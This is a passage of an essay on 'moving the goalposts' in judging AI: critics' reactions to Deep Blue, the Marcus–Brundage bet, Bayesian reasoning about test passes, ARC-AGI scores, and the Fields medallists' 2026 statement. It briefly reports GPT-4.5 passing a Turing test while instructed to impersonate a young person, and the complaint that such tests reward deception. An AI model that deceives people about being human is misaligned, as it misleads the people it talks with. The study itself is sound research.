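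3. When a machine achieves that result, do they change their mind about anything?

After the 1996 match, the philosopher John Searle called chess "a trivial game" and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, because he had already written a book against the idea of mechanical thought and had never treated chess as a test of it. His standard was consciousness. A machine would have to worry about its next move, or about whether its wife was bored by the length of the games. But no test score could meet that standard, so it can't help predict which tasks machines will manage next.

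Ernest Davis argued much less well in 1996 than he did later. In his review of Hofstadter's book, written after Kasparov won the first match, Davis called the chess forecast "thoroughly disproved". He then argued that the match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game to find the machine's weakness. He added that the essential point would stand even if a later machine won, as one did the following year. Davis should not have counted Kasparov's victory as evidence for an argument that he thought would survive a defeat.

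Davis also listed simple questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Those questions are fair tests, and any current chatbot can answer them. He later wrote most of the Winograd schemas and then helped report that programs had reached the human score on them.

In his 1998 article "Chess Is Too Easy," Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed writing stories as a better test than chess. But according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he also argued that computers would never be the intellectual equals of people, so a computer that passed his new test would have been unlikely to change his mind.

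Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has been more specific. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about a list of ten tasks, one of which is writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus passes the first two questions. The third can't be answered until the bet is settled, although he and his co-authors did concede that programs had beaten the Winograd schemas.

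### What a pass is worth

The best argument for revising tests is that each was only an easily measured proxy for an ability that is hard to measure, and a program can do well on the proxy without having the ability. Melanie Mitchell warned in 2021 that the names of benchmarks obscure this difference. A program can outscore people on the questions in a "reading comprehension" test without reading better than they do. McDermott had made a similar complaint in the 1970s about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "understand".

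François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the argument its most general form in 2019. Skill at any one task, he argued, can come from built-in knowledge or an enormous amount of practice, so it is weak evidence of intelligence. He thought intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns something new. AlphaGo is a good example of skill gained through practice, since it needed far more games than any professional could play.

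The strength of this argument depends on how easily a system can pass the test by using shortcuts. Suppose a system with real understanding passes 95% of the time, and one without it passes 60% of the time by using shortcuts. A pass multiplies the odds that a system understands by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A failure multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one-eighth. A sceptic can therefore consistently treat a failure as strong evidence against understanding and a pass as weak evidence for it.

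But weak evidence adds up. If failing a test lowers the odds, passing it must raise them, because able systems, which fail the test less often, also pass it more often. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, and sees eight independent passes of this kind should end up at about 40 to 100, or 29%. Even if the eight passes share so many causes that they count as only three, the odds still rise to about 4 to 100, or nearly 4%.

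A sceptic may have good reasons not to change their mind, such as newly discovered failures that offset the successes, like the trick that lets amateurs beat KataGo. But if AI passes every test the sceptic proposed and their conclusion doesn't change at all, it wasn't based on those tests, and the failures they cited in 2010 weren't evidence for it either.

Hofstadter eventually changed his mind as the results accumulated. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He listed Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, the Go programs, steadily improving translation, sensible answers to hard questions, and poetry as what had changed his view. He said "my whole intellectual edifice, my system of beliefs" was collapsing, and that he found it terrifying.

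Chess is first on that list, although Douglas Hofstadter had twice dismissed it as evidence about machines. Poetry is last, and he had said in 1996 that literature from a computer would be a terrible thing, so he reacted much as he had predicted. He also came to think that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

He thought that machines had not yet overtaken people, because GPT-4 still made too many mistakes. Asked how soon it would happen, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

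### Promoters who lowered the bar

Enthusiasts have moved the goalposts too, by making their standards easier to meet. Herbert Simon followed up his 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion by helping to design a program meant to think like a grandmaster. In 1996 he admitted that he had not expected brute force to succeed, but he still said "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program could recognise useless lines of play and discard them. The Spokesman-Review reports that he thought Deep Blue and people both combined search with selection, only in different proportions. He may be right, but that standard is much looser than the one he had set out to meet.

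The Turing test has suffered more from this than any of the eight tasks. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. He meant this as a forecast of progress, but the organisers of a 2014 contest in London treated it as a pass mark. Their winner, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. It claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues call the chatbot "clearly non-intelligent".

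Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a stricter version of the Turing test in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges would pick a program indistinguishable from people half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang.

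Without those instructions it won only 36% of the time, so much of its success depended on the role. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won 23% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4o. Levesque and his colleagues had already complained in 2012 that the test rewards deception, which supports anyone who now objects that it rewards acting. Still, a machine has met the five-minute version of a standard that people argued about for 75 years, and that deserves some weight.

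### Three ARC tests in seven years

Chollet turned his argument into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help much.

| Test | Released | New difficulty | High score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
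| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | A new rule in every puzzle | 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder rules | 91.25%, December 2026 | About 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 99.9%, September 2026, with OpenAI's own set-up | About 6 months |

Each version lasted about a third as long as the one before. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's o3 model got the first score by using a great deal of computing power, while the second comes from a contest for programs that can run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best contest entry a year earlier had scored 24.03%, and that four teams have now passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Commercial models may have passed 85% sooner.

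ARC-AGI-3 changed the test more than ARC-AGI-2 did. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive intelligence. In the third, a program has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out the goal, and adapt as it plays.

Chollet does fairly well on the three questions. He published his doubts about ordinary benchmarks in 2019, along with the first version of his own. The prize has a pass mark. When o3 did well in December 2024, he called it a genuine advance, though not yet human-level general intelligence. He also said he would be persuaded when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is demanding, since one remaining type of puzzle is enough to keep AI from meeting it. But it can be met, and the shrinking lifetimes in the table suggest that such tasks are getting harder to find.

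The latest argument is about who sets the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the official software that connects a model to the games. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when space ran out, and the score tripled. The model finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

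OpenAI changed the conditions after seeing a result it didn't like, which would look bad if a sceptic had done it. The change is still reasonable, because people playing a game remember what they did a minute ago. The fairest solution is to publish both figures. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software, at a cost of about $26,000. That software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special set-up. Whether AI has met the third test depends on whether such software counts as part of the AI.

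### When the proxy is a famous theorem

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement making a version of the proxy argument about their own field. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The signatories accepted that language models could solve major problems in many areas. But they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies that treat famous problems as benchmarks are harming mathematics.

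The medallists explained that the proxy used to work because a person who solved a famous problem almost always needed new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company produces proofs quickly and rushes to announce them, the field can get the answers without the ideas. The medallists also complained that such announcements leave no time to credit earlier work properly.

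This differs from the AI effect because the signatories questioned what the results were good for without denying that the machines were capable. Their view of mathematics was also on record long before AI could prove anything important. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the real job of mathematicians is to help people understand mathematics.

But mathematicians had set up the proxy themselves. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians chose the seven Millennium Prize problems as targets and attached a million dollars to each. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, made a related criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but said that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers.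 He thought it strange to build a system that rewards output and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

The other response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept proofs that rely on computers, and the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem from the last century, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. If celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for machines, Nguyen would count that as a discovery about the problems. Hofstadter drew the same conclusion about chess in 1996, though he was playing down a machine's achievement and Nguyen was welcoming one.

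Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He writes that he failed but learned a lot from trying, which is the kind of benefit the signatories fear losing.

The declaration is weakest on the second question because it doesn't name a result that would show AI contributing to understanding. The medallists' account of how a proof becomes a textbook suggests that mathematicians could check whether people who read an AI's explanation of a new proof can then use the proof's method on a different problem.
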